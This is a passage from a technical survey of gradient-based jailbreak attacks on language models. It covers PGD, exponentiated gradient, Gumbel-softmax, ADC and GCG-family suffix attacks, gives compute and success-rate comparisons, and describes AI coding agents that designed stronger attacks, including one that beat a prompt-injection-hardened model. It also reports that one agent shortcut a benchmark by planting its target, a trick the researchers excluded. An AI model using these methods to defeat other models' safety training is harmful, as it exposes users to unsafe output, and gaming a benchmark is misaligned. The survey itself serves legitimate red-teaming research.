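Biswas and colleagues found that the relaxation error stayed large even with the entropy projection of Geisler and colleagues. They had written their own version from the published description, so the misprinted condition may have contributed. To concentrate the mixtures, they added two terms to the loss:

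$$F(X) - \tau H(X) + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{X} \,|\, X)$$

$F$ is the cross-entropy of the target, $H$ is the entropy of the mixtures and $\tilde{X}$ contains the heaviest token from each row. Apart from a constant, the KL term is the negative logarithm of each row's largest weight, so minimising it increases that weight. But minimising $-\tau H$ raises the entropy, which spreads the weight over more tokens.

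The two terms therefore work against each other. For two tokens, leaving out constants and the factor $\tau$, their sum is 0 both for (0.5, 0.5) and for a single real token, and reaches its minimum of −0.28 at (0.78, 0.22). With 32,000 tokens, the minimum has only about 12% of the weight on the heaviest token and spreads the rest evenly. Reversing the sign of the entropy term would make both terms favour real tokens.

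The group's follow-up, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, prints the same formula. It describes the entropy term as encouraging smoother distributions in one place and sparsity in another. Plots in both papers show that the largest weights rose much higher with the entropy and KL terms than without them. The tests switched both terms on or off together, so the KL term alone may have concentrated the weights. A misprint is also possible, but the printed entropy term is standard in optimal transport, where it has a smoothing effect.

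The terms were weak in any case, because $\tau$ rose only from 0.00001 to 0.001. At the highest $\tau$, 20 positions could gain at most about 0.15 nats over real tokens from the printed terms. That matters only once the loss on the target is close to zero.

### Computing the weights from scores

Softmax makes projection unnecessary because it turns any scores into valid weights. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses softmax in GBDA, which takes gradient steps on the scores to lower the average loss over Gumbel-softmax samples.

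Guo and colleagues designed GBDA to attack text classifiers by altering text while preserving its meaning. They added one penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability and another for changes in meaning. The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% when classifying news by topic.

The table extends the earlier Gumbel-softmax example, in which "blue", "grey" and "green" have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. It shows the sample at three temperatures and how fast the sample's "blue" weight changes with the score for "blue".

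| Temperature | Sample | Slope for "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.503, 0.261, 0.236) | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (0.892, 0.065, 0.043) | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | more than 99.999% "blue" | 0.00002 |

At the lowest temperature, the gradient almost vanishes. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, shows that the gradient shrinks exponentially with the ratio of the top score's lead to the temperature.

*In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) explains why peaked samples don't imply peaked weights. At any temperature, the token with the highest noisy score is "blue" with probability 0.5, "grey" with 0.3 and "green" with 0.2. Lowering the temperature only moves each sample closer to its highest-scoring token. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly every sample is almost a real token, but that token is "blue" only half the time.

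This matters when the attacker needs one real prompt. If all 20 positions had weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the sequence of highest-weight tokens would come up in about one sample in a million, so a low average loss would be weak evidence that this sequence has a low loss. For real tokens, the average can't be lower than the loss of the best sequence, so a perfect optimiser could put all the weight on that sequence, but the attack isn't guaranteed to get that far. Guo and colleagues therefore draw several real sequences at the end and stop when one fools the classifier.

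Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, uses the same relaxation but lowers the temperature during the search. One schedule falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.1. Another falls from 2.5 to 1.0 in the first half, to 0.5 in the next quarter and to 0.01 in the last. The attack ends by taking the highest-scoring token at each position. According to the paper, the falling temperature should close the relaxation gap, but unless the scores also separate, the final tokens may differ from most of the samples.

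The main advantage of the Gumbel-softmax relaxation is speed. Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG on the same hardware, because it doesn't test a batch of candidate prompts at every step. *GhostPrompt* (2026) uses the relaxation to attack vision-language models. It alternates between changing an image by projected gradient steps and changing a text suffix through the Gumbel-softmax, then takes the most probable tokens as the suffix.

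Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, argue against using softmax at all. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is

$$x_i \Big( g_i - \sum_j x_j g_j \Big),$$

so it shrinks with the token's weight. A token with a weight of one millionth gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be. Exponentiated gradient descent doesn't have this factor, since it changes the logarithm of the weight by $-a g_i$ before normalising. Soft-GCG applies Adam to the scores, which offsets much of the shrinkage.

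### Reducing the number of tokens

Hu and colleagues work on the weights directly and limit how many tokens at each position can have any. Their attack, ADC, starts with mixtures of the whole vocabulary and tightens the limit as it gets closer to the target. The limit is

$$S = e^{w},$$

where $w$ is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly. With three wrong tokens, each position can mix about 20 tokens. With one, the limit is 2.7, and with none it is 1, which leaves only real tokens. For Llama 2, eleven or more wrong tokens remove the limit altogether, because $e^{11}$ exceeds the size of the vocabulary.

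If $S$ isn't a whole number, the attack varies the limit between positions. With a 20-token suffix and a limit of 2.7, 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with $S = 1.2$, though no whole number of errors can produce that value. They also write $S$ as the exponential of the loss in one place, so the rule they ran may differ from the printed one.

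After each gradient step, ADC keeps the $S$ largest entries in a row, sets the rest to zero and divides by the sum. With $S = 2$, the row (0.7, 0.5, 0.05, −0.2) becomes (0.58, 0.42, 0, 0). The nearest valid mixture is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), so this isn't a Euclidean projection, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. As in PGD, a token that has lost all its weight can regain it in a later step.

The limit can loosen again. If forcing the rows onto real tokens makes the model miss part of the target, $w$ rises and the next step allows mixtures. Hu and colleagues compared this with fixed limits on the AdvBench requests:

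| Tokens allowed per position | Success on Vicuna 7B | Success on Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Llama 2, allowing three tokens throughout never worked, probably because the search settled on mixtures with no equivalent in real text. Allowing only one also did badly, which is consistent with how hard it is to move between real tokens by gradient steps. These results are much stronger evidence for controlling the mixtures than the small gain Geisler and colleagues measured from their entropy projection. However, the rule needs a fixed target whose tokens the attack can check, so it can't be applied directly to a judge's score.

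ADC also depends heavily on momentum, a running total of past gradients that fades slowly. Without it, success on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. Setting a token's weight to zero doesn't erase its momentum, so small updates can build up until the token regains weight, much as they do in PEZ's continuous copy. The learning rate mattered far less, with success between 95.0% and 96.2% for rates from 1 to 100. Dividing by the sum removes most of the effect of increasing the step size once steps are much larger than the old weights.

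### Pulling embeddings towards the average

Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, drop token weights and optimise the embeddings themselves. For a suffix of $m$ vectors $e_i$, they add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert e_i - \bar{e} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average embedding of the vocabulary. At the end, the attack replaces each vector with the nearest token's embedding.

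The penalty limits how far this last step can move a vector. By the triangle inequality, a vector's distance to its nearest token is at most its distance to the average plus the distance from the average to the token nearest the average. But the second distance isn't zero, so a vector at the average can still be far from every token. If the only tokens were at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from both. Like the clipping box for embeddings, the penalty keeps vectors out of remote regions but doesn't push them towards any particular token.

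In practice, Chacko and colleagues use weight decay, which shrinks each vector slightly at every step. This pulls the vectors towards zero rather than the average embedding $\bar{e}$, but they found that $\bar{e}$ was close to zero in all the models they tested. Their printed algorithm adds the gradient instead of subtracting it, which would raise the loss, but the formula in their text has the correct sign.

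The table compares the methods with the attack by Geisler and colleagues in the first row.

| Method | Update | Exact zeros | Added randomness | Conversion to real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the simplex | Gradient step, then nearest mixture | Yes, and tokens can return | Start and restarts | Heaviest token at every step, best prompt kept |
| Exponentiated gradient descent | Multiply by an exponential, divide by the sum | Only in the limit | Start | Heaviest token at every step, best prompt kept |
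| GBDA | Gradient step on softmax scores | No | Gumbel noise at every step | Several sequences sampled at the end |
| Soft-GCG | Gradient step on softmax scores, falling temperature | No | Gumbel noise at every step | Highest score at the end |
| ADC | Momentum step, keep the largest entries, divide by the sum | Yes, and tokens can return | Several starts, and positions chosen for a fractional limit | Heaviest token at every step, stop at first success |
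| Regularized Relaxation | Gradient step on embeddings with weight decay | Has no token weights | Slight noise at the start | Nearest embedding at the end |

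## How does projected gradient compare with greedy token search?

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack most researchers use as a baseline, works on real text throughout. It changes one token at a time and uses the gradient only to choose which changes to test. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and GCG start with the same gradient but use their computation very differently, and neither consistently outperforms the other.

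### Estimating the effect of a swap

The method grew out of attacks on text classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to find the single character in a news article whose replacement would do most to make a classifier mislabel it. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ lowers one entry of a one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, the loss should change by about

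$$\Delta L \approx G_b - G_a.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement in the article. Measuring the effects directly would take a separate forward pass for each replacement. In one article, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the label from world news to science and technology.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to make several changes, keeping the ten most promising altered versions at each stage. This search fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when they counted only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. A greedy search, which keeps only the best version, did worse, particularly at high confidence.

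*AutoPrompt* (2020) used gradients to choose whole tokens for prompts that reveal what early language models such as BERT had learned, for example facts or how to judge the sentiment of a sentence. In each round, it tested replacement tokens at one position in the prompt and kept the best one.

### One step of GCG

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, made what looks like a small change to this procedure. Instead of picking a position first, GCG considers replacements at every position of the suffix. With the usual settings, a step goes as follows:

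1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix's one-hot vectors.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries.
3. Make 512 candidate suffixes, each of which replaces one token of the current suffix with a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. Compute the exact loss of every candidate.
5. Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss.

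A 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The shortlists reduce these to 5,120, and GCG tests about a tenth of those. Each position's shortlist can be made without $G_a$ because every swap there replaces the same token.

Suppose one position contains "red", and the gradient entries for "red", "blue" and "green" are 0.4, −1.1 and −0.6. The estimated change in loss from switching to "blue" is −1.1 − 0.4 = −1.5, and for "green" it is −1.0. If GCG tests both and finds that "blue" raises the loss by 0.3 while "green" lowers it by 0.7, it picks "green". The gradient estimates ranked the two swaps in the wrong order, but the error wasted only the forward pass used to test "blue".

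GCG takes the best candidate even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This sometimes helps the search leave a poor region, but the last suffix may not be the best one found.

Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna 7B produce exact target strings. GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, while PEZ and GBDA, the two relaxed attacks they tried, never succeeded. GCG did much better than AutoPrompt because it considers replacing tokens at every position. At each step, AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position, even if the token there is already a good one.

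### Many tests or many steps

Geisler and colleagues ran GCG on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, and each step took 1.3 seconds. Computing the gradient took only about 0.1 seconds, and testing the candidates took the rest. A standard run of 500 steps therefore takes about 11 minutes and tests 256,000 candidates.

By a standard estimate, PGD can take about 129 steps with the computation GCG uses for one. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token and a backward pass takes four, so computing a gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes. A GCG step computes a gradient and runs 512 forward passes to test candidate prompts, for a total equivalent to 515 forward passes. A PGD step computes a gradient and runs one more forward pass to test the real prompt, for a total equivalent to 4.

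| | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Input between steps | Real tokens | Mixtures of tokens |
| Positions that change in a step | One | All |
| Effect on the real prompt | Replaces a token | Often none |
| Role of the gradient | Shortlists swaps | Sets the direction of the step |
| Randomness within a step | Which swaps to test | None |
| Work that fills the processor | Many candidates for one request | Many requests at once |
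| Length of a run in the 2025 experiments | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |

Changing all positions together helps when tokens work only in combination. Suppose a target becomes likely if the suffix contains "New York", but neither word has any effect alone. Let $u$ be the weight of "New" at one position, let $v$ be the weight of "York" at the next, and let the loss be $1 - uv$. GCG starts from other tokens, so $u$ and $v$ are both 0. Swapping in either word alone leaves the loss at 1, so GCG has no basis for choosing that swap over any other that leaves the loss unchanged. PGD might start from mixtures with $u = v = 0.1$. Both slopes are then −0.1, so the attack raises both weights. This makes the slopes steeper, and the weights keep rising until the two words dominate their positions.

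GCG has the advantage when mixtures of tokens behave unlike real tokens. It computes every gradient at a real prompt and checks every swap before making it, so it has no relaxation gap. PGD can run for hundreds of steps improving a mixture that has no good equivalent in real text.

The two attacks also suit different workloads. PGD needs many requests to keep the processor busy, while GCG can keep it busy with candidates for a single request.

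### Success rates side by side

In their 2024 paper, Geisler and colleagues gave each attack 60 seconds per request and counted a response as a success if it contained no refusal phrases. They used a judge instead in their 2025 HarmBench tests, and the rates below are for the affirmative target. Biswas and colleagues compared PGD and GCG with exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) on 50 requests from each of four benchmarks. They counted a response as a success if one judge classified it as harmful and a second scored it above a threshold, and they tried two thresholds.

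| Test | PGD | GCG | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, Vicuna 1.3 7B, 60 seconds per request | 87% | 83% | GBDA 40% |
| 2025, Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 86% | |
| 2025, Llama 3 8B | 57% | 35% | |
| 2025, Llama 2 7B | 17% | 32% | |
| EGD study, Llama 2 7B, stricter threshold | 7.0% | 10.0% | EGD 14.5% |
| EGD study, Falcon 7B, stricter threshold | 19.0% | 45.5% | EGD 47.0% |
| EGD study, Vicuna 1.5 7B, stricter threshold | 18.5% | 21.0% | EGD 25.5% |
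| EGD study, Vicuna 1.5 7B, looser threshold | 29.5% | 25.5% | EGD 31.5% |

PGD led GCG by only about four requests out of 100 in the 2024 test. The 2025 differences on Llama 2 and Llama 3 are too large to be chance, but PGD did better on one model and GCG on the other. Averaged over the five models in that experiment, PGD succeeded on 54.2% of requests and GCG on 54.6%.

At the stricter threshold, EGD had the highest success rate on four of the five models in its own study, though often by a small margin. On Llama 2, it had 29 successes out of 200, and GCG had 20. On the fifth model, MPT 7B, GCG succeeded 42% of the time and EGD 39%. Biswas and colleagues also ran the embedding attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* and replaced its final vectors with the nearest tokens. This attack had the lowest overall success rate on every model, which fits the earlier evidence against converting to text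 only at the end.

### Why the rankings disagree

GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B is 10% in the EGD study at the stricter threshold, 32% in the 2025 HarmBench test and 54% in Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack tests. This range is wider than most gaps between attacks within a single study. The studies used different requests, judges and settings, so PGD's rate in one paper can't be meaningfully compared with GCG's in another.

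The judge's threshold can even reverse a ranking. In the EGD study, GCG beat PGD on Vicuna by 2.5 percentage points at the stricter threshold but lost by 4 points at the looser one, even though the responses were the same. PGD evidently produced more responses that scored between the two thresholds.

The 60 seconds per request in the 2024 test is an average over 25 requests that PGD attacked in parallel, so the whole batch took 25 minutes. This is a fair measure for a developer who wants to test thousands of prompts. Someone with a single request would probably wait longer than 60 seconds, because one request can't use the processor's full capacity.

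In those 60 seconds, PGD took about 1,700 steps and GCG about 18. Each GCG step changes one token, so GCG didn't have time to replace all 20 tokens in the suffix. This version of GCG was also slow, testing about 77 candidates per second (0.3 steps per second with 256 candidates per step) on an older A100 processor. The version that Geisler and colleagues timed in 2025 tested over 400 per second, using a faster processor and reusing the computation for the unchanged start of the prompt. Faster hardware would speed up PGD too, but the 2024 paper's claim that PGD is up to ten times as fast applies to a particular GCG implementation on particular hardware.

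The EGD study instead gave every attack the same number of steps. By the count above, this let GCG do over a hundred times as much computation as EGD or PGD, which makes EGD's lead more impressive and GCG's lead over PGD hard to interpret.

Another difference in the 2025 experiments was that PGD could change 50 tokens and GCG only 20. Being able to change more tokens can only improve the best achievable loss. The extra tokens may therefore explain part of PGD's lead on Llama 3, although PGD did not lead on Llama 2.

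Tuning and implementation affected PGD more than GCG. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues tuned PGD on Vicuna but had to halve GCG's usual number of candidates because of limited memory. Biswas and colleagues ran their own version of PGD, based on the misprinted description, with a step size of 0.01 instead of the 0.11 in the 2025 experiments. Their PGD did far worse than GCG on Falcon, but Geisler and colleagues had found PGD more efficient than GCG on that model. A poor reimplementation could plausibly explain the conflict.

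### One compute budget for every attack

*Claudini* (2026) is the widest comparison so far. It describes AI coding agents that write new attack programs, starting from 33 existing attacks that the researchers had tested under equal conditions. Each attack had to find 15 tokens that would make a model produce ten random tokens. The random target removes any advantage from knowing how models refuse requests. Each attempt was limited to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that allows about 290,000 forward passes, enough for roughly 550 steps of GCG or 70,000 of PGD.

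The table gives the average loss in nats per token for some of the attacks, without extra tuning. The last column is the average over five models.

| Attack | Type | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM | Greedy | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 3.23 |
| TAO-Attack, swap rule only | Greedy | 5.16 | 3.84 | 2.93 | 3.26 |
| GCG | Greedy | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 4.43 |
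| PGD | Relaxed | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxed | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | Greedy | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Relaxed | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxed | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 11.21 |
| Regularized Relaxation | Relaxed | 17.75 | 13.53 | 20.80 | 16.48 |

GCG, PGD and ADC are practically tied in eighth, ninth and tenth place, and the seven attacks above them are all descendants of GCG. The other relaxed attacks in the table did far worse. PGD and ADC both force most weights to zero, while GBDA doesn't, so the benefit of relaxation depends heavily on how the attack controls its mixtures.

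The ranking of attacks also changes with the model. PGD beat GCG on Qwen and Llama 2 but did worse than GCG on Gemma 7B. ADC had the lowest loss of any untuned attack on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, at 0.27 nats, but one of the higher losses among the leading attacks on Llama 2. The ranking can also differ between tasks on the same model. On Llama 2, PGD did better than GCG at forcing random tokens but much worse at jailbreaking.

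None of the older attacks came close to solving the task on average. A loss of 4.4 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1.2% per token. (The paper's formula sums the loss over the target, but the published values fit an average. Guessing uniformly from Llama 2's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.4 nats per token, or 104 for ten tokens.) A solution should exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the target itself and an instruction to repeat it. One of the agents, GPT-5.5, noticed this, put the target into the starting suffix and reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen. The researchers excluded this trick because it doesn't test the search. It does show that a high loss on this task reflects a weak search rather than a robust model, as in the solvable tests that Carlini and colleagues built in 2023.

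Tuning changed the results as much as the choice of attack did. The researchers tuned each of 25 attacks on Qwen, using 100 trials of an automatic tuning program. GCG's average loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26, which would have put it level with the best untuned attacks. But tuning an attack on one model can make it worse on another. ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on Qwen but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama 2. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 comparison, because PGD had been tuned on the model where it won.

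The benchmark measures only how well an attack forces exact tokens. To make the attacks comparable, the researchers removed parts designed for jailbreaking, including PGD's extra weight on the first target token. They also replaced the judge in REINFORCE-GCG with a count of matching tokens. With a random target, almost no response matches at first, so REINFORCE-GCG had little signal to optimize and finished near the bottom, although it was far better than ordinary GCG in jailbreaking.

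### Better ways to choose a swap

Most methods derived from GCG keep its basic loop and change how it picks or combines token swaps. MAC averages the gradient over several steps, which makes the shortlist of swaps less erratic. MC-GCG combines several of the best swaps from one step, so it can change more than one token at a time. In *Claudini*, MAC had an average loss of 3.85 and MC-GCG had 3.88.

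Besides penalising refusals, TAO-Attack changes the rule for ranking swaps. Let $d$ be the difference between a candidate token's embedding and the current one, and let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the embedding. GCG ranks tokens by the estimated fall in the loss,

$$-g \cdot d.$$

A token can score well on this measure simply because it is far away, where the linear estimate is least reliable. TAO-Attack first ranks tokens by direction alone,

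$$\frac{-g \cdot d}{\lVert g \rVert_2 \lVert d \rVert_2},$$

and shortlists the best. It then samples from this shortlist, favouring tokens with a larger estimated fall.

Suppose the loss falls fastest along the first coordinate, so that $-g = (1, 0)$. Token A has a difference of (3, 4) and token B has (2, 0.5). GCG scores them 3 and 2, so it ranks A higher, although most of the move to A is in an irrelevant direction. Their direction scores are 0.60 and 0.97, so TAO-Attack ranks B higher.

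Nearest-token projection also penalises distance, because it effectively subtracts $\lVert d \rVert_2^2 / (2a)$ from GCG's score, where $a$ is the step size. With $a = 2$, A scores −3.25 and B scores 0.94, so projection also picks B.

*Claudini* tested TAO-Attack's ranking rule on its own, with ordinary cross-entropy, and the rule lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. After automatic tuning, however, GCG reached 3.26 and the TAO rule 3.46. The rule is better than GCG's at the default settings, but tuning GCG may improve it at least as much.

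Several other variants did worse than the original GCG. GCG++ averaged 6.83 nats, and Faster-GCG was close to GBDA. Their developers had tested them on different tasks, but the results are a reason to check a newer variant before treating it as a stronger baseline.

### What the AI agents built

The main agent in *Claudini* was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in the coding tool Claude Code. It read the existing attacks and their results, wrote a new attack, tested it, and repeated this about 100 times. It developed its attacks on Qwen, Llama 2 and Gemma 7B in turn. The researchers then tested the attacks on new random targets and on two other models.

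The agent's best attacks had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier attack after tuning. They build on ADC, the relaxed attack that gradually limits how many tokens each position can mix, and add LSGM, a change to the gradient taken from a GCG variant. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to its input, so the gradient can travel backwards through the layer or directly past it. LSGM shrinks the part that goes through, which gives the direct path more influence. The agent used a milder version of LSGM and retuned ADC's other settings.

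Kimi K2.6, working separately, arrived at the same combination. This suggests that the result isn't specific to one agent, although both had the same library. When Claude started with only GCG and had to find other ideas online, its best loss on the Qwen training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning published methods. The more original ideas were ways to escape when the search stalled, such as replacing random tokens after several steps without progress.

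The gains were uneven:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned | 3.05 | 2.72 | 5.32 | 3.55 | 1.68 |
| PGD, untuned | 3.54 | 3.64 | 7.12 | 6.04 | 1.88 |
| Agent's attack, version 53 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 3.30 | 0.67 |
| Agent's attack, version 82 | 4.49 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 1.41 |

The agent's attacks were much better than either older method on Llama 3 and the smaller Gemma, which the agent had never used. The average hides that they were worse than both methods on Llama 2, even though the agent had run 44 of its experiments on that model.

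These results still show that relaxed attacks had considerable room to improve. Plain ADC was slightly worse than GCG on average, yet it became the basis of the strongest general attack in the study. PGD might also improve with similar work. The agent tried PGD with LSGM only once, without tuning it, and got a loss of 8.66 on Qwen. An EGD-based attack with several restarts reached 3.61 on the same model after a little tuning.

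The improvement carried over to the more realistic task of making Meta-SecAlign 70B reply with the single word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. This model was trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The best agent-designed attacks succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned attack from the literature. Relaxation isn't the better starting point for every task, though. Against a safety classifier, the agents' best attacks combined greedy methods.

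### How much the gradient helps

GCG could work without a gradient by testing 512 random swaps per step. In the 2025 ablation by Geisler and colleagues, random swaps beat ordinary GCG when REINFORCE was used to select among them. But random swaps did worse than gradient-guided swaps whenever both attacks used the same selection rule, so the gradient provides useful information.

Geisler and colleagues suspect that the affirmative target's gradient was good enough for choosing the shortlist because GCG tests so many candidates. With 512 varied swaps to choose from, GCG can start from a rough shortlist and use exact tests to reject the bad swaps.

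The gradient was much more valuable for forcing random tokens. *Claudini* included four attacks that use no gradient, and their average losses ranged from 10.5 to 15.7 nats, compared with 4.43 for GCG. The researchers counted only forward passes toward these attacks' compute, so the extra compute for a backward pass doesn't explain the gap. Some of the four ran without components designed for jailbreaking, such as special prompt templates, which put them at a disadvantage, but the task probably matters more. A random swap has a fair chance of helping a jailbreak because many different responses can count as success, whereas forcing random tokens requires one exact sequence.

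Using gradients doesn't guarantee a good attack either. AutoPrompt uses the same kind of gradient as GCG but still averaged 9.24 nats, and GBDA and PEZ did worse than the best gradient-free attack.

In principle, an attacker could also use less accurate gradients that take less compute to obtain. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* tests this on embeddings, using a simple linear formula to predict the gradients. The table shows success rates on HarmBench for Qwen3 4B.

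| Number of steps | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 3.9% |

With a single step, the predicted gradient succeeded about half as often as the exact gradient but processed 60.5 prompts per second instead of 5.1. It therefore produced 4.1 successful attacks per second instead of 0.65, which the paper reports as a 532% increase.

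Extra steps helped only with exact gradients. A likely reason is that each step moves the input further from the prompts the predictor was trained on, so its errors grow. This is a serious limitation for PGD, which relies on thousands of small steps. By the earlier count, removing the backward pass would halve the computation in a PGD step, but the steps would have to remain accurate. GCG can work with a rougher gradient, but computing it faster would save little time. On the H100, even eliminating the gradient computation would shorten a GCG step only from 1.3 seconds to 1.2.

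## Do inputs found on one model work on others?

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can optimise an input on a different model (the source) and then try it on the target. The input transfers if it has the same effect on the target. For example, a suffix that makes an open model more likely to write "blue" might also make a closed model more likely to write it.

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes transfer from universality. A universal input works with many different prompts, even if only on one model. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), for example, one five-token sequence cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

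Transfer also differs from running an attack again on a new model. The agent-designed attacks in *Claudini* worked on models that the agent had never used, but the researchers reused only the algorithm. They had those models' weights and searched for new tokens on each one.

Geisler and colleagues did not test whether their inputs transfer to other models in their 2024 paper on PGD, and Biswas and colleagues left this to future work in their paper on exponentiated gradient descent. Most of the evidence on text therefore comes from GCG. The GCG results are a reasonable guide because all three attacks output real tokens, though PGD may find suffixes that transfer better or worse.

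### Why transfer can work or fail

Models that learned from similar text tend to respond to text in similar ways, even if they represent it differently inside. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two networks that compute the same function. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels, so the outputs match for every $x$, and any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$.

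Suppose one network stores two numbers as $(a, b)$, another stores them as $(b, a)$, and both output $a$. Adding 0.1 to the first entry in each network raises the first network's output by 0.1 but leaves the second's unchanged.

If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second's output as to raise it. The average size of its effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of its effect on the first, or 1.2% for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B.

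This suggests that text can transfer between unrelated models but optimised embeddings can't. Gupta and colleagues tested whether embeddings transfer by optimising 80 free vectors on one language model and using them on others with embeddings of the same length. The vectors mostly had no effect. But when they used 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, saved before and during fine-tuning on three datasets, vectors optimised on one version often worked as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between two versions' representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

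The proof assumes that the two networks agree on every input. We can expect real models to agree on ordinary text, but much less so on the gibberish that GCG usually produces. The search also follows the source model's gradient, so it can exploit quirks that no other model shares. Different tokenisers are another obstacle, because the target may split the suffix into tokens that the attacker never tested.

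### The dispute over text suffixes

Adversarial inputs were known to transfer between small text classifiers before the same effect was reported on chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), sequences optimised on an LSTM, an older kind of network, cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on closed models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

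Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the attack with the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on a wider range of open models, 13 in all. They measured how much adding each suffix to 25 requests raised the share of harmful responses. Some suffixes transferred to models such as MPT 7B, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes made on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

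Some of these failures reveal little about transfer, because GCG often failed on the source model too. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful responses by only four percentage points on average. The failures of suffixes optimised on Vicuna are more informative, because Vicuna is easy to attack.

The target's safety training seemed to matter a great deal, since the models that resisted best had learned from human or AI preferences between responses. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a base Llama 2 on responses from the safety-trained version. The fine-tuned model refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the original, but GCG jailbroke it within a few steps. Suffixes that worked on models fine-tuned this way usually worked on requests the search had not used, so they were universal even when they did not transfer to other models.

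### How much depends on the target and the prompt

*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran GCG on five models of about seven billion parameters each and tried each model's suffixes on all five. The table gives success rates for 100 requests, with the suffix at the end of the prompt.

| Source | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
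| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

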